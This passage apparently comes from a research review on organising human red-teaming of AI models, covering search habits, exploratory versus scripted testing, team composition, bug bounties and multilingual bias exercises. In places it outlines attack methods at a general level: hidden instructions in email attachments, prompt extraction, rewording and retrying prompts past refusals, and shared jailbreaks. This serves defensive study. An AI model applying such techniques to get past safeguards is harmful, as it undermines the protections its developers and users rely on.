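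Creativity is even harder to assess. The novices in the GPT-3.5 experiment found a new approach that worked, which suggests that people can have good ideas without much expertise. But participants proposed two other new strategies after the experiment, and neither worked when the researchers briefly tried them. Variety alone didn't help much in the tests by Timm and colleagues, where the random attacks used a wider range of components than the expert's but far fewer of them worked.

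Yu and colleagues also judged variety by reading the attempts, and reported no measure of each participant's creativity. To find out whether creative people make better red-teamers, researchers would have to test creativity before the session, give everyone the same targets and the same amount of time, and count the separate weaknesses each person found. Otherwise, they could easily call a red-teamer creative just because an unusual attack happened to work.

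## How effective red-teamers search

A red-teamer with plenty of ideas still has to decide which to try first and when to give up on it. Experienced attackers of software and of language models describe these decisions similarly, but we can't tell from their descriptions whether their habits work. Researchers have run experiments on a narrower question, whether testers find more problems when they explore freely or when they follow a script.

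### The search loop

The most detailed account comes from a study of reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without seeing its source code, often to find weaknesses in it or to analyse malicious software. For *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers' Processes* (2019), Votipka, Rabin and colleagues observed 16 reverse engineers with at least three years' experience. Each engineer repeated a recent job of their choice and explained their decisions along the way. They took a quick overview of the program, scanned the parts that looked promising, and ran small experiments to test their guesses. They used the results to guide further scanning, and repeated these two steps until they had what they needed.

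The overview was usually quick. Fifteen of the 16 listed the pieces of text and the system functions in the program, which suggested where to look. Seven ran the program to see how it behaved. One checked early which protections were switched on, having lost time in the past by overlooking them. Someone attacking an AI assistant might instead read its documentation, list the tools it can use and send it some ordinary requests.

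The engineers then guessed where a weakness might be, mostly from experience. When experience didn't help, they used simple rules, such as starting with the largest function. In *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) looked more closely at where such guesses come from by interviewing 12 professionals who test customers' systems for security weaknesses, with an average of nine years' experience. These testers often attributed their guesses to intuition, but when questioned further they could usually say what had prompted one. It might be a feature that is hard to build securely, such as file uploads, a programming language with a bad reputation, or a flaw they had recently read about. They also worked out how the system should behave and looked for departures from that, for example by logging in as one user and trying to open another user's data.

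It makes sense to test guesses with little effort at first. Votipka and colleagues saw the reverse engineers read code line by line only when it was short and simple or when the program was hard to run, and never for more than 50 lines. Ceccato, Tonella and colleagues (2017), in *How Professional Hackers Understand Protected Code while Performing Attack Tasks*, found a similar preference in three reports by professional penetration testers, who narrowed their attack to a manageable part of the program and then chose the easiest path.

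Red-teamers should sometimes run a quick test first even if it is less likely to succeed. Suppose one guess has a 30% chance of being right and takes an hour to test, while another has a 10% chance and takes five minutes. A red-teamer who tests the quicker guess first needs 5 + 0.9 × 60 = 59 minutes on average to find a failure or run out of guesses. The other order takes 60 + 0.7 × 5 = 63.5 minutes. If the failures would be equally serious, it is best to start with the guess that has the highest chance of success per minute of testing.

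A system's reply to a test can be hard to interpret. Happe and Cito's testers often altered a valid request and got an error message, which could mean that they had found a weakness, that a filter had stopped them, or that the program had a harmless bug. They chose their next attack based on which explanation they believed. A red-teamer who gets a refusal from an AI product has a similar problem, because the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter.

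For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. Some of the interviewees gave a model hidden instructions that they had written themselves. Because they knew what the model was supposed to conceal, they could tell from its replies whether an attack had extracted it.

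After reading the reply, the red-teamer continues, varies the attempt or abandons it. Inie and colleagues' interviewees mostly made these choices as they went along, and many relied on a sense of what a model would do. They reworded requests, asked for another reply to the same request in case it came out differently, or asked for slightly more with each message. They also started new conversations, since an unwanted idea can persist in an old one. One interviewee said that once a model had put werewolves in a story, the only way to remove them was to go back to a point before they appeared.

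People may also abandon a test because they have learned enough from it. One of the reverse engineers was reading a function line by line when he noticed that it counted from 0 to 51. He realised it was handling a deck of cards, so he stopped reading and returned to the code that had called it.

It is hard to know when to give up after repeated failures. Suppose a red-teamer thinks there is a 50% chance that a filter has a certain weakness, and that if it does, each attempt has a 10% chance of success. After ten failures, the chance that the weakness exists has fallen to about 26%, and after 20 to about 11%, so it is probably time to move on. But if each attempt has only a 1% chance of success, the chance that the weakness exists is still about 45% after 20 failures. A red-teamer used to easy targets may therefore give up too soon on a well-defended one. The calculation also holds only if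 the attempts are independent. Twenty versions of one prompt that differ by a few words may all fail for the same reason, in which case the red-teamer learns little more about the filter than from a single attempt.

### What interviews cannot show

These accounts agree with one another, but they don't show that the habits they describe make people better at finding failures. Votipka and colleagues acknowledge that a study like theirs can't show how common or how effective a process is. For example, 14 of their 16 engineers took notes, but the study didn't include people who are bad at the job, who may take notes just as often. The engineers had also rated their own skill.

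The other studies chose people in similar ways. Happe and Cito approached only professionals with at least four years in security, and Inie and colleagues began with the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaks. One professional red-teamer in the second study struggled to think of a time when the team had failed to make a model misbehave. Someone who always succeeds eventually can't easily tell which habits helped.

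Another problem is that both studies relied on memory. Votipka and colleagues asked the engineers to include steps that had not helped, but the engineers already knew the outcome and may have described their search as more orderly than it was. Ceccato and colleagues had only the reports that the penetration testers wrote afterwards, which did not record the share of time spent on each activity.

Interviews are still a good way to find out which habits are worth testing. To learn whether a habit works, researchers need to have some people follow it and others not, then compare what the two groups find.

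### Free exploration against a script

Itkonen, Mäntylä and Lassenius, who recorded the eight professional testers described earlier, made such a comparison in 2007. They gave 79 advanced software engineering students an open-source program with both natural and seeded faults. Each student tested it in two 90-minute sessions, exploring freely in one and following test cases in the other. The two approaches did not differ significantly in how many faults the students found, how severe the faults were, or how hard they were to detect.

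A replication with 51 students, who tested a text editor, gave the same result. In both experiments, though, exploration took less total work because nobody had to write test cases. The scripted sessions in both also produced more false reports, possibly because people who concentrate on following the steps pay less attention to what the program is supposed to do.

Afzal, Ghazi and colleagues (2014) got a result more favourable to exploration in four experiments with 24 practitioners and 46 students, again using 90-minute sessions. Ghazi and other colleagues later wrote that exploratory testing could be more effective in practice than scripted testing and very effective at detecting critical defects.

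Results like these depend partly on how researchers count the time spent writing scripts. Exploration has an advantage when scripted testers have to write their test cases during the session, because they have less time left for testing than if the cases had been prepared beforehand. A red-team organiser should include the writing time when a script will be used once, but can largely ignore it when the same script will be run on every new version of a model.

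The comparison closest to red-teaming comes from security. *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) compared exploratory and systematic testing of OpenMRS, a medical records system with nearly four million lines of code. For the exploratory testing, 62 students on a graduate security course each spent three hours looking for weaknesses however they liked. For the systematic testing, students and researchers wrote and ran 131 test cases based on a published security standard. The researchers then checked the results and merged duplicates.

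Exploration found 185 weaknesses, of which the researchers classed 165 as more severe. The test cases found 37, including 32 more severe ones. However, 119 of the 165 were injection weaknesses, in which an attacker enters commands where the system expects ordinary data. The students found 100 weaknesses of a single type within a short period. If we leave out injection weaknesses, exploration found 46 more severe ones and the test cases found 27. The researchers also counted similar flaws separately unless they knew one repair would fix them all, which probably favoured whichever method found many of the same kind.

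Each method found weaknesses that no other technique in the study found, 11 for the test cases and 157 for exploration. The test cases found weaknesses in nine of the ten categories on a standard list of web security risks, compared with seven for exploration. Automated scanners that read the source code found 823 weaknesses, mostly less severe, and the other techniques found only one of these.

Elder and colleagues designed their study as a follow-up to one from about ten years earlier, in which Austin and colleagues tested three smaller medical records systems and got the opposite result. The table compares the two studies, with OpenMRS in the first row and Austin's three systems below.

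| System | Exploration time | Weaknesses found by exploration | Rate per hour | Weaknesses found with test cases | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMRS | 62 people, 186 hours | 185 | 2.22 | 37 | 0.69 |
| OpenEMR | 6 people, 30 hours | 12 | 0.40 | 63 | 0.55 |
| Tolven | 1 person, 15 hours | 0 | 0 | 36 | 0.94 |
| PatientOS | 1 person, 14 hours | 1 | 0.07 | 37 | 0.55 |

The hourly rates for OpenMRS are averages of what 12 student teams reported. They count a weakness once for each team that found it, so they are higher than the rate for the whole class, about one distinct weakness per hour of exploration.

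The content of the scripts explains part of the reversal. In Austin's study, 58 of the 137 test cases checked whether the system properly logged who did what. Logging failures made up 99 of the 136 weaknesses that the test cases found. Without them, the scripts' lead would have been 37 to 13. Elder's team had only five test cases on logging. The results of scripted testing therefore depend heavily on what the script's writer chose to check.

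The explorers also differed. Elder's students explored at the end of their course, after months of learning about security and writing test cases for the same system. The scripted work may therefore have contributed to some of what they found by exploring. Elder also had 62 explorers, whereas two of Austin's systems had only one each, who may have been unlucky or unsuited to the task.

Following test cases yielded between 0.55 and 0.94 weaknesses per hour on all four systems, while exploration yielded between zero and 2.22. Four systems are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if the results of exploration depend more on who does it. An organiser with strong red-teamers who know the product probably has more to gain from letting them explore. With one inexperienced red-teamer, a script is the safer choice, though for an AI model it will cover only failures somebody has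 already imagined.

### Sessions with a mission

Testers can work anywhere between complete freedom and a full script. DevelopSense's *Defect Detection Efficiency*, a practitioner's critique of the 2007 experiment, objects to the common habit of treating exploratory testing as a technique. *Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) proposes a five-level scale of how much the tester is told in advance. The right-hand column below applies these levels to a hypothetical email assistant.

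| Level | What the tester receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Freestyle | The target only | "Here is the assistant." |
| High exploration | A goal | "Find out whether an outsider can get at private messages." |
| Medium exploration | A goal and some restrictions | The same goal, but only through attachments |
| Low exploration | Steps to follow, with a free choice of data | Send an attachment with a hidden instruction, ask for a summary, and check what the assistant does |
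| Fully scripted | Steps and data | The same steps, with the attachment supplied |

The written brief is called a test charter. *A Decision Support Method for Recommending Degrees of Exploration in Exploratory Testing* (Ghazi, Petersen and colleagues, 2017) describes how session-based test management uses charters to organise exploration. The tester works on one charter for a fixed, uninterrupted period and produces an account that someone else can review. The manager knows what each session was for and how long it took, and the tester can still follow up anything interesting during the session.

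For *Exploratory Testing*, researchers discussed the five levels with 20 practitioners at four companies in Sweden. The practitioners thought that greater freedom helped testers find important and unexpected faults, reduced preparation and kept people motivated. Several said that newcomers often find faults the existing team has missed. But one warned that a tester without enough skill would be "completely lost" in freestyle testing, and another suggested that a mentor set the newcomer something to explore and then discuss the results. A charter with a clear goal may suit newcomers best, since it gives them a starting point while leaving them free to notice what others have missed. These are opinions, and most of the practitioners worked at companies that relied mainly on scripted testing.

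The researchers also devised a way to divide testing time between the levels. A team divides 100 imaginary dollars among criteria such as learning and ease of reproducing faults, then rates each level from 1 to 3 on every criterion. Each level's share of the total weighted score becomes its share of the time. Seven testers at Ericsson tried this, and the result suggested that they should explore more than they did. The method is useful for starting a discussion, but its percentages shouldn't be taken literally. With five levels and ratings from 1 to 3, every level receives between about 8% and about 43% of the time, whatever the team thinks of it.

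### Keeping track of exploration

One of the two main drawbacks the practitioners saw in exploration was that it is hard to say afterwards what has been covered. A tester who has completed 100 test cases can show which parts of the product they tested, while one who has explored for two days and found nothing may have little to show. This matters for AI products because a developer may treat an absence of findings as a sign of safety, and it is hard to tell whether it is one if nobody recorded which harms and kinds of attack the red-teamers tried.

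The other drawback was that faults found by exploring are harder to reproduce. Developers want the exact steps, but testers who stop to write down each one lose some of the freedom that makes exploration useful. Faults in language models are even harder to reproduce because the same prompt can get different replies and an attack may depend on everything earlier in the conversation.

Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no organised way of recording their prompts or the replies, only scattered notes and documents, and many thought they ought to do better. Hobbyists may not have needed better records, since they usually spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on an attack. Professional red-teamers have more need of them because they have to persuade a developer that the failure is real.

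Software can do much of the recording without interrupting the search. Elder's students filmed their three-hour sessions and said aloud when they found a weakness, then wrote each one up as a test case that someone else could run. A red-team organiser can automatically save every conversation, along with the model's version and settings, and ask the red-teamer only for a short note on what each line of attack was meant to test. Repeatable findings can then go into a script for testing the next version. Ghazi's practitioners likewise suggested exploring early in a project and using scripts later to check that old faults have not returned.

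### Fixation on familiar attacks

Relying on experience saves time, but it can lead to fixation, where someone keeps using a familiar attack or searching a familiar place when another would be more productive. Happe and Cito warn that their interviewees may find weaknesses in the areas they concentrate on while overlooking many elsewhere. Finding one weakness also draws more attention to that area, which leads to more discoveries there and makes the original choice look even better.

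A tester's own record can therefore be misleading. Suppose someone spends 90 hours attacking file uploads and finds nine weaknesses, then spends ten hours on everything else and finds two. They found one weakness every ten hours in file uploads and one every five hours elsewhere, even though file uploads account for nine of the 11 findings. Two findings are too few to be sure of the second rate, but they are a good reason to spend more time outside file uploads. The tester could work out these rates from a log of sessions and their missions, but not from a list of findings.

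People may also stick with a method because changing it is inconvenient. One reverse engineer found the switch from reading code to running it "a little daunting" and preferred to stay with the tools already set up. Others may not consider an attack because it seems outside the job. A tester told Happe and Cito that nobody hunts for entirely new flaws when testing a company's internal network. Skipping that search may be sensible when a test lasts only a week or two, but it can leave those flaws for someone else to find.

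People who attack language models can also become fixated on each other's ideas. Inie and colleagues describe a small online community whose members constantly borrowed and adapted one another's prompts. This spread good ideas quickly, but it also led many people to try similar things. In the later GPT-3.5 experiment, the self-described experts mostly imitated published jailbreaks, while novices' attempts were more varied.

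Inie and colleagues observe that specific techniques often become outdated sooner than the broader strategies behind them. One of their interviewees had heard that the standard form of prompt injection did not seem to work on Anthropic's model, and wondered whether prompt injection had lasted only from early to late 2022, but attackers were still hijacking agents with it in the 2025 contest. A red-teamer whose favourite prompt has failed should therefore try other ways of carrying out the same idea before abandoning it.

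Checklists are the most common remedy. All of Happe and Cito's interviewees combined intuitive exploration with a checklist or standard when testing web applications. Some also used colleagues as what the researchers call a "human checklist". The testers thought written lists worked better for web and mobile applications, which resemble one another, than for internet-connected devices, which vary widely. AI products also vary a good deal, so a general list may miss what is specific to each one.

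The evidence that checklists help is mixed. Only the test cases found 11 of the weaknesses in OpenMRS, which suggests that a systematic pass can catch what explorers miss, and a checklist helped testers in the experiment by Poon and colleagues described earlier. But in an experiment on code review, a security checklist brought no significant improvement beyond asking reviewers to focus on security, which alone made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. This was true even when the checklist was tailored to the flaws in the code. A checklist may do little for people who already know what they are looking for and have little material to search.

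A grid is more flexible. One of Inie's interviewees listed 10 to 20 kinds of attack along one side of a spreadsheet and characteristics such as race, gender, age and disability along the other, then looked at where they crossed. Fifteen kinds of attack and eight characteristics would give 120 combinations. That is too many to explore thoroughly, but a red-teamer could see from the empty cells which combinations they had been avoiding.

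New team members may also help. A practitioner in Ghazi's focus groups said their team found new defects every time somebody joined. Some of this may come from the extra hours of testing, but the focus groups can't show how much. A team can also agree to look briefly at the whole target before anyone examines one part in depth.

None of these studies tested whether such remedies reduce fixation in people who attack AI models. A simple experiment would give red-teamers the same target and the same number of hours, and require a random half of them to switch to a different kind of attack after a set number of failures. If the rule helped, that half should find a larger number of distinct weaknesses. But the rule might also make people drop an attack that needed only a few more tries, especially on the best-defended models, where even a good attack rarely works.

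## Who should be on the team, and how to divide the work

A red-teamer who keeps returning to a favourite attack will miss failures that a colleague might see, so organisations usually put several people on one target. But a second or third person may add little if their blind spots are similar to those of the people already there.

### What a new member adds

If n people search separately, and each has a chance p of finding a particular failure, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

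1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If five people each have an independent 30% chance of finding any given failure in a product, the team will find about 83% of the failures.

Some failures are much harder to find than others, though. Suppose half the failures are easy and half are hard, and each person has a 55% chance of finding any given easy one and a 5% chance of finding any given hard one. The average chance is still 30%, but the five people will now find 98% of the easy failures and only 23% of the hard ones, or 60% overall. Reaching 83% would take about 21 people.

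Most of the extra effort goes into finding the easy failures again. A sixth person just like the other five would raise the team's share by only 2.4 percentage points. Someone who never finds an easy failure, but has a 30% chance of finding each hard one, would raise it by 11.6 points. Working alone, this person would find 15% of the failures, half as many as anyone else on the team. To work out how many failures a new member can be expected to add, multiply, for each failure,

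(new member's chance of finding it) × (chance that everyone else misses it),

and add up the results. The best candidate is therefore the one who finds what the present members miss, who may not be the one with the highest individual score.

The formula also assumes that people's successes are independent. Red-teamers who took the same course and read the same forums tend to miss the same failures, so five of them may find little more than two would.

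### How much findings overlap

Security professionals who search the same system often find different things. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked ten of them to spend at least ten hours each looking for vulnerabilities in a university's live network. Together they found 49, but nobody found more than 13. Most of the ten found the same two vulnerabilities, while most of the others were found by only one or two people. However, the network had about 8,000 computers, so some people may have missed a vulnerability because they never looked at the machine it was on.

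A 2019 student competition gives a closer comparison, because each team attacked its own copy of a fictional bank's network, which was much smaller. *Examining Penetration Tester Behavior in the Collegiate Penetration Testing Competition* (Meyers, Almassari and colleagues, 2022) lists 37 vulnerabilities that the ten teams reported.

| Number of teams that found it | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16 |
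| 2 or 3 | 14 |
| 4 to 8 | 5 |
| All 10 | 2 |

If the teams had been equally good and the vulnerabilities equally easy to find, we would expect about seven vulnerabilities to be found by only one team and none to be found by all ten. The real figures look more like the example with easy and hard failures. All ten teams noticed that a database still had its default password, but only one noticed that a machine was running an outdated version of Linux.

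The published counts also show that each extra team tends to add less. Averaged over all possible combinations, one team found 9.8 of the 37 vulnerabilities, two found 15.5 and five found 26.8. A tenth team still added 1.6. But the best team found 18, more than an average pair, so an organiser who can identify an outstanding team may do better to hire it than two ordinary ones. Meyers and colleagues did not know how many vulnerabilities the organisers had planted, so there may be others that no team found.

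These figures concern whole teams. Contests in which some teams write programs and others attack them provide some evidence about what individual members add. According to *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (2019), attacking teams found, on average, about one more security bug for each additional member. Larger teams may have differed in other ways, such as how seriously they took the contest. The average also can't hold indefinitely as teams grow, because new members would increasingly find bugs that others had already found.

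### Specialists

Competitive hackers often avoid duplication by giving each person a speciality. For *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security*, Cuevas, Hogan and colleagues (2021) interviewed 17 members of the top five teams in picoCTF 2019, a two-week capture-the-flag contest in which 18,201 teams solved at least one problem. The 124 problems fell into six categories, such as cryptography and attacks on websites. The top three teams consisted of specialists who each took charge of a category. The fourth had specialists and one generalist, and the fifth had a more even mix of the two.

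The top three teams worked entirely online, and the members of two of them had never worked together before. They chose recruits by speciality and by results in earlier contests. Because their roles were clear, they needed little discussion to avoid working on the same problem twice, but a specialist who got stuck might have nobody to ask. The two best teams gave members a second speciality to deal with this, and others relied on people with a general knowledge of every category.

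Cuevas and colleagues did not interview any unsuccessful teams, which may have had specialists too. The contest was also easier to divide than an AI product, because the organisers had labelled every problem. An assistant's undiscovered failures have no labels, so a red-teamer assigned to privacy can't know in advance which ones are privacy failures.

Whether to specialise depends partly on how quickly people run out of ideas. Suppose a privacy expert and a prompt-injection expert have two days to test an assistant. In one day, each has a 50% chance of finding any given failure in their own field and a 20% chance in the other's. If they swap fields after the first day, they can expect to find 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 60% of the failures. If they stay in their own fields and the second day is as productive as the first, they can expect to find 1 − 0.5² = 75%. But if they use up their best ideas on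 the first day and the second raises their share only from 50% to 55%, swapping is better. A sensible compromise is to start people in their own fields and swap them when new findings become rare.

A team can also divide the work by method. *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021) reports that each technique it compared found types of weakness that the others missed. For an AI assistant, one person might hold long conversations with it while another plants instructions in documents and a third reads ordinary users' complaints.

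No matter how the team divides the work, each member needs to see what the others are doing. All five picoCTF teams had trouble with this. They tried chat channels, a shared spreadsheet and a task board, and none of these met all their needs.

### Passing hard targets to experts

Teams can also divide work by difficulty. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues compared two ways of doing this in November 2019, with 12 volunteers from US Cyber Command. Most applicants had less than a year of hacking experience.

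In the depth-first approach, the whole team concentrates on a few important targets, while in the breadth-first approach, the team works through a long list and gives up quickly on anything difficult. Beginners, whom the researchers call apprentices, try standard tools on each target. When they get stuck, they write down what they learned and move the target to a queue for more experienced "journeymen", who can alter a program so that the tools work on it. Masters, who can build new tools, take the targets that everyone else has failed on or that are exceptionally important.

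The researchers formed two teams of six with similar experience. Each team spent four days working depth-first and four days working breadth-first, in opposite orders. The software came from an old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for internet routers. Teams had two programs to attack when working depth-first and could choose from about 1,000 others when working breadth-first.

Both approaches relied on fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one crashes it. The team's main job was to write harnesses, which connect the fuzzing tool to a program. Afterwards, the researchers ran every harness in three 24-hour trials and counted the distinct bugs.

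| | Harnesses | Bugs in each trial |
|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |

Breadth-first work produced roughly 11 times as many bugs as depth-first work. The teams wrote about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found about twice as many bugs. The difference was statistically significant for the two teams combined, but not for either alone under the researchers' strict threshold. Breadth-first work also turned up more dangerous bugs, including several in each session that let a program write outside its permitted memory. The teams found none of that kind in the depth-first sessions.

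One objection is that 1,000 programs contain more bugs than two. The two were also harder to analyse than the average program on the long list. Nosco and colleagues accept this, but reply that it is why a team shouldn't commit to one target too early. That is a good answer for a team that can choose its targets, but it doesn't help one whose client wants a particular product tested. Persistence can also be worthwhile on an important target. The researchers mention a Google team that spent a year on Apple's Safari browser and found 26 bugs.

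The experiment also changed several things at once. Breadth-first teams had more targets, permission to give up and a queue for hard cases, so the results don't show how much the queue contributed. The two team leaders were among the researchers, who already favoured the breadth-first approach but tried not to let this affect the work.

The participants all thought novices could contribute more easily to breadth-first work. They also found it less frustrating, though it made them feel less like part of a team. When the researchers paired a novice with an expert, the expert often spent more time teaching than hacking. Written notes let an expert help without sitting beside anyone.

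A company with 50 AI assistants could divide the work similarly. Beginners would try known attacks on all 50 and record the results, and experts would start with the assistants that had resisted. A team with only one product could divide it by tool, language or type of harm. But if the product is a single well-defended model, the beginners may soon run out of attacks to try, and the experts will have to do most of the work.

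### Crowds of occasional finders

Bug bounties get findings from a few regulars and many people who contribute once or twice. *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), an analysis by the security company Trail of Bits, found that most participants in six sets of bounty data had sold only one or two bugs, while the top 1% sold far more. Six people earned 161 bounties in data from the bounty platform HackerOne, an average of 27 each, and seven people sold Facebook 274 bugs, an average of 39 each.

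The occasional finders, as a group, still supplied most of the bugs. If seven people were 1% of Facebook's participants, there were about 700 in all. Each of the others must have sold at least one bug, so the top seven supplied at most about 30% of the total. The same calculation for HackerOne gives less than a quarter. A company that had hired only the top finders would have missed most of the bugs, unless those people could have found the others' bugs too.

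The pooling formula shows why large crowds can be useful. If each person has a 1% chance of finding a failure, five people will find it about 5% of the time, but 500 people will find it more than 99% of the time, provided they all look for it. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2016), cited by Cuevas and colleagues, gives evidence that crowds find more bugs, but also that bounty hunters rush to new programmes in search of higher payments and easier bugs. A hard failure in an old product may therefore get little attention, even if many people have signed up.

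Crowds also duplicate a lot of work. According to Cuevas and colleagues, 30% to 40% of bounty reports describe a bug that someone else has already reported. Usually only the first report earns money, so someone can spend weeks on a bug and get nothing. Cuevas and colleagues suggest letting bounty hunters form teams and divide the work, as the contest teams did, but have not tested this.

Duplicate reports can help the organiser judge how urgently a bug needs fixing. *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021) argues that the number and severity of reports are not enough to measure a programme's value, because they leave out how likely others were to discover the same bug. If five bounty hunters report the same bug in a week, a criminal may well find it soon, so repairing it is urgent.

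The crowds are still growing. According to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*, Microsoft paid 562 researchers in the year to June 2026, up from 344 the year before. They came from 64 countries and were paid for 2,531 reports. Part of the growth came from a wider choice of targets and from reports that people produced with AI.

### Languages and cultures

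A red-teamer who can't read Tamil has almost no chance of noticing that a reply in Tamil is insulting. Adding more people who can't read it won't help, because they would almost certainly miss the insult too. Translation software would help with the literal meaning, but it may hide the tone that makes a reply offensive.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran an exercise in late 2024 to look for failures of this sort. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* describes an event for 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, from nine countries in Asia and the Pacific, and a later online round with more than 300 people. Participants in both rounds tried to get four language models to produce stereotypes about groups in their own countries. Campaign Asia reports that the experts succeeded 1,335 times, and that the organisers confirmed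 1,887 of the 3,104 online submissions. The models, which included Claude 3.5 and a version of Llama 3.1, are now out of date.

A single prompt was enough in 86.1% of cases, so attacking skill probably mattered less than knowing which stereotypes to look for. These vary by place. In *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an official told GovInsider that race may matter more in Singapore, and religion or geography elsewhere.

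The exercise showed that these failures were common and that local experts could find them. It had no comparison group of outsiders, so it can't show how many of the failures they would have found. Language matters for security as well as for bias. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a later round in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to get AI applications to leak data. According to GovInsider, the applications were weaker in regional languages than in English, so a team that tested them only in English would have overestimated their security.

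Testers sometimes need to know more than the language they are testing in. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a researcher who pointed out that telling someone they have asked a good question is normal in English but sounds strange in Korean. Another researcher they interviewed asked a model in English and Chinese whether using a phone for a long time would harm their eyesight. The English reply was a sarcastic warning about going blind, and the Chinese reply was that there was nothing to worry about. A tester would have to read both replies to see that they conflict.

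All 22 researchers in that study had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red-teaming. One team collected a list of social stigmas to test, then kept only those that seemed reasonable to its members and to people living in the United States, so any that mattered only elsewhere would not have been tested. Several of the researchers saw a need for outside help. One said that only a professional could judge whether instructions for making poison gas were accurate.

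Fifteen of the 22 were PhD students and few worked in industry, so company teams may be more varied. Siva Kumar (2025), in *An inside look at Microsoft's AI Red Team*, wrote that the team's members spoke 17 languages. Microsoft's new alliance funds 18 university labs on six continents and is recruiting specialists in particular languages and regions. Siva Kumar argued when announcing it that no internal team could cover all these languages and regions alone, but gave no figures for how many extra failures the wider group had found.

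### People whom the failure would hurt

Members of a group may be better than outsiders at finding failures that harm it. Google DeepMind tested this in *STAR* (2024), a method for red-teaming language models. Members of a demographic group carried out half of the attacks aimed at that group, and outsiders carried out the rest. Two annotators then rated each conversation, and a third person settled disagreements.

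*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a finding that members of the stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. This suggests that outsiders overlook or underrate some of the harm. But the finding concerns how people judge replies, and someone who is good at recognising an insult may be no better at getting a model to produce one.

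Kim and colleagues studied red-teaming by 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Many Koreans regard them as inferior to graduates of prestigious universities in the capital. Each participant spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express this prejudice. The participants made 82 attempts and rated 52 as successful, 14 as ambiguous and 16 as failures.

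Many attempts drew on participants' own lives. For example, a private tutor had heard that parents in one district wanted only tutors from famous universities, and used this to write a scene in which a parent talks about a tutor after an interview. An outsider might not have thought of that situation, but the study had no outsiders for comparison, and the researchers gave everyone templates for general attack strategies. Participants who were better at detecting bias also had more successes, but they graded their own attacks, so they may have counted more replies as biased.

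The participants' distress and negative feelings rose sharply, and they came away thinking that others valued their group less, although their self-esteem as individuals did not change measurably. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers enough to recommend further support. These included a pounding heart, shame, and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. That is about one affected participant for every ten successful attacks. The study offered rest breaks and information about counselling, and the researchers had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of trauma, so a less careful organiser might do more harm.

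The same people often valued the experience. Fourteen of the 20 said 45 minutes was too short, and many felt they were protecting others. The study can't show how much of the distress came from belonging to the group, since an outsider might also be upset after reading offensive replies for 45 minutes.

An organiser could reduce the burden by asking group members to suggest situations and review a sample of replies, while other people carry out most of the attacks. The *STAR* result gives some reason to think this would keep much of the benefit, because the clear difference group members have shown is in recognising harm. Group members would still have to read some offensive replies.

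### Different failures and more serious ones

A varied team may find more kinds of failure without finding more of the serious ones. In the student competition, eight of the ten teams found a flaw that let an attacker run any code on the bank's database server. The flaws that only one team found included a page that revealed which usernames existed, which is usually a smaller problem, but also a database injection weakness, which can be very serious. All ten professionals whom Lin and colleagues tested found at least one critical vulnerability. The usability evaluators in Jacobsen and colleagues' experiment also agreed more about severe problems than about minor ones. When severe failures are easy to find, extra people will mostly add minor ones. This may not hold for a product that has been through several rounds of testing, because its makers will have repaired the obvious failures.

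The evidence that people with different backgrounds find different failures is strongest for language, since someone who doesn't speak a language may be unable to find the failures in it. There is only weak evidence that different backgrounds lead to more serious findings. Developers in Følstad's study gave higher priority to problems reported by subject experts, and group members gave higher harm ratings in *STAR*, but neither result shows that a mixed team finds more severe failures than an equally skilled team of similar people.

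A failure's severity also doesn't show how many people it will affect. An English-speaking team might need months to find a failure that occurs only in Thai, while Thai users could encounter it on the first day. So an organiser should compare candidates with the people who will use or attack the product, as well as with one another. If a medical chatbot will serve patients in five languages and the team speaks two of them, a moderately skilled red-teamer who speaks the other three will probably add more than another expert in jailbreaks.

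## Instructions, time, access and pay

After choosing the right people, an organiser still has to decide what to ask them to do, how long to give them, how much to tell them about the target system and what to pay them for. Each decision makes some failures easier to find and others harder.

### What the instructions ask for

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026) compares 228 exercises and methods, of which 38 used people and 190 automated attackers. The researchers found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions.

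| Dimension | Range |
|---|---|
| Subject | Any harmful behaviour, or one field such as medicine |
| Length | One line to several hundred words |
| Examples | None, suggested topics, or complete attacks |
| Definitions of harm | None, or many categories with criteria for each |
| Expertise | Anyone, or licensed professionals |
| Target and access | A chat window, or a direct software connection to an agent |
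| Rules of conduct | A list of forbidden actions, or an order to ignore ethics |
| Role | Attacking only, or also judging and reporting |
| Evaluation | A yes or no afterwards, or a score after every attempt |
| Format | Free-form reports, or a fixed template |
| Limits | 30 minutes to two weeks, sometimes with a cap on attempts |
| Timing | Everyone together, or each in their own time |
| Incentives | Fees, prizes, or an appeal to help make AI safe |

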